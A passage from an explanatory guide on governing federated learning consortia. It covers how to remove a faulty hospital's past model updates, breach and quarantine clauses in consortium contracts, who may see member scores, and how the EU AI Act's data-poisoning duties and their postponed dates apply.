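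Besides restoring D's reputation, the group needs to recalibrate D's threshold using rounds with the new scanner. If D's round scores now average 0.58, its reputation will fall below 0.60 again after 20 rounds although nothing is wrong, and under the old threshold the group would soon repeat the same inquiry.

### Removing a past contribution

Removing D's faulty updates is harder than ignoring its future ones. Rosendal and Oprescu call an exclusion *shallow* if it affects only later rounds and *deep* if it also removes a member's past influence. A deep exclusion requires either recalculating the affected rounds or *unlearning*, which covers methods intended to remove a contribution from a trained model.

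Subtracting the old updates doesn't work, because the other members have reacted to them. In the earlier example, three hospitals prefer a value of 0 for one parameter and a faulty fourth prefers 1. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each hospital's update covers half the distance to its preferred value.

| | Honest updates | Faulty update | Parameter after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
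| Round 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.125 |
| Round 2 | −0.0625 each | +0.4375 | 0.1875 |

Each of the faulty hospital's updates had a weight of a quarter, so together they added 0.234 to the parameter. Subtracting this from 0.1875 gives −0.047 instead of 0, because the honest hospitals' updates had already moved the parameter back towards 0 in the second round.

The exact way to remove a faulty member's influence is to return to a model saved before its first bad update and train again without that member. The honest members must calculate new updates, since their old ones started from affected models. *Fast, Private, and Protected* returns to a saved model when a round makes the error rise too much, but a fault that takes six rounds to detect requires an older copy. Storing the copies is rarely a problem. A model with 11 million parameters takes up about 44 MB, so 100 saved rounds need about 4.4 GB.

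Continued training may also be enough. In the example, the parameter would fall from 0.1875 to 0.006 after five rounds without the faulty hospital. A backdoor might last longer, because honest members have no records containing the trigger and so do little to correct it.

### Contracts and access to scores

Federations are still working out rules for such cases. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing frameworks as proofs of concept that don't adequately address unauthorised participation and misuse. The US National Cancer Institute and its sites have been working on a member agreement and a transactional agreement, according to the institute's *Federated Learning* page. Hospitals in a European heart-disease project have a joint data protection agreement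 that sets out responsibilities and what happens after an incident, according to CVDLINK's *Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health* (2026).

Model contracts for European research projects are more specific, although they cover all kinds of research. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) requires members to promptly report any problem likely to affect the project. In the scanner case, D would have had to report the thickness error after finding it. The general assembly can declare a member that breaks the agreement a "Defaulting Party". The consequences can include suspending its payments, ending its participation and transferring its tasks to others. A departing member must still supply the documents for its time in the project, which would help an inquiry continue after the member is excluded.

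A common version of the breach clause requires written notice and gives the member 30, 45 or 60 days to fix the breach (Law Insider, *Common use of Breach Clause in Contracts*). The general assembly decides on the consequences only if the member doesn't or can't fix it. A variant in Law Insider's *Common use of Defaulting Party Clause in Contracts* allows 30 days and requires the breach to be "substantial".

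This procedure protects an accused member but is too slow to protect the model. If the group trains once a day, a faulty member could send 30 updates before the notice period ends. The contract should therefore allow a short quarantine without a finding of breach, and reserve exclusion for the formal procedure. It should also state that a low score is a reason to investigate, not a breach in itself.

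Companies also need to agree on who may use the model after a member is excluded. EFPIA's *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025), written for partnerships between the EU and health industries such as drug makers, defines the right to use results using the terms of the contract and the grant. MedTech Europe's *Industry associations consortium agreement template for IHI projects* (2022) has separate clauses on liability between members, claims by outsiders and termination. A wrongly excluded company would want to know in advance whether the liability clause covers its losses.

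Scores can be sensitive, because a low one may reveal unusual patients or damage a bank's standing with its competitors. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends reporting results for each participant "where permitted and appropriate", and checking whether the figures reveal anything about very small groups. A sensible default is that members see their own scores and thresholds, and only the coordinator and the people running an inquiry see everyone's. Removing names doesn't help much in a group of four, because the others can easily guess which hospital is the outlier.

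### The duty to address data poisoning in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some groups to consider poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Where appropriate, security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which would include honest ones.

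It's less clear how the article applies to a hostile member. A hospital that belongs to the group is not obviously an unauthorised third party, although the passage on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be. In the article, "model poisoning" means attacks on pre-trained components, so the term is a poor fit for a member that directly manipulates its update. A cautious group would prepare for both kinds of attack. The article doesn't prescribe reputation scores or exclusion, so the group can choose other measures.

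These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so this date matters to banks that train a lending model together.
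- **2 August 2028** for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 15 where product law already gives equal protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A hospital group should therefore check the rules again before it settles its procedures for 2028.
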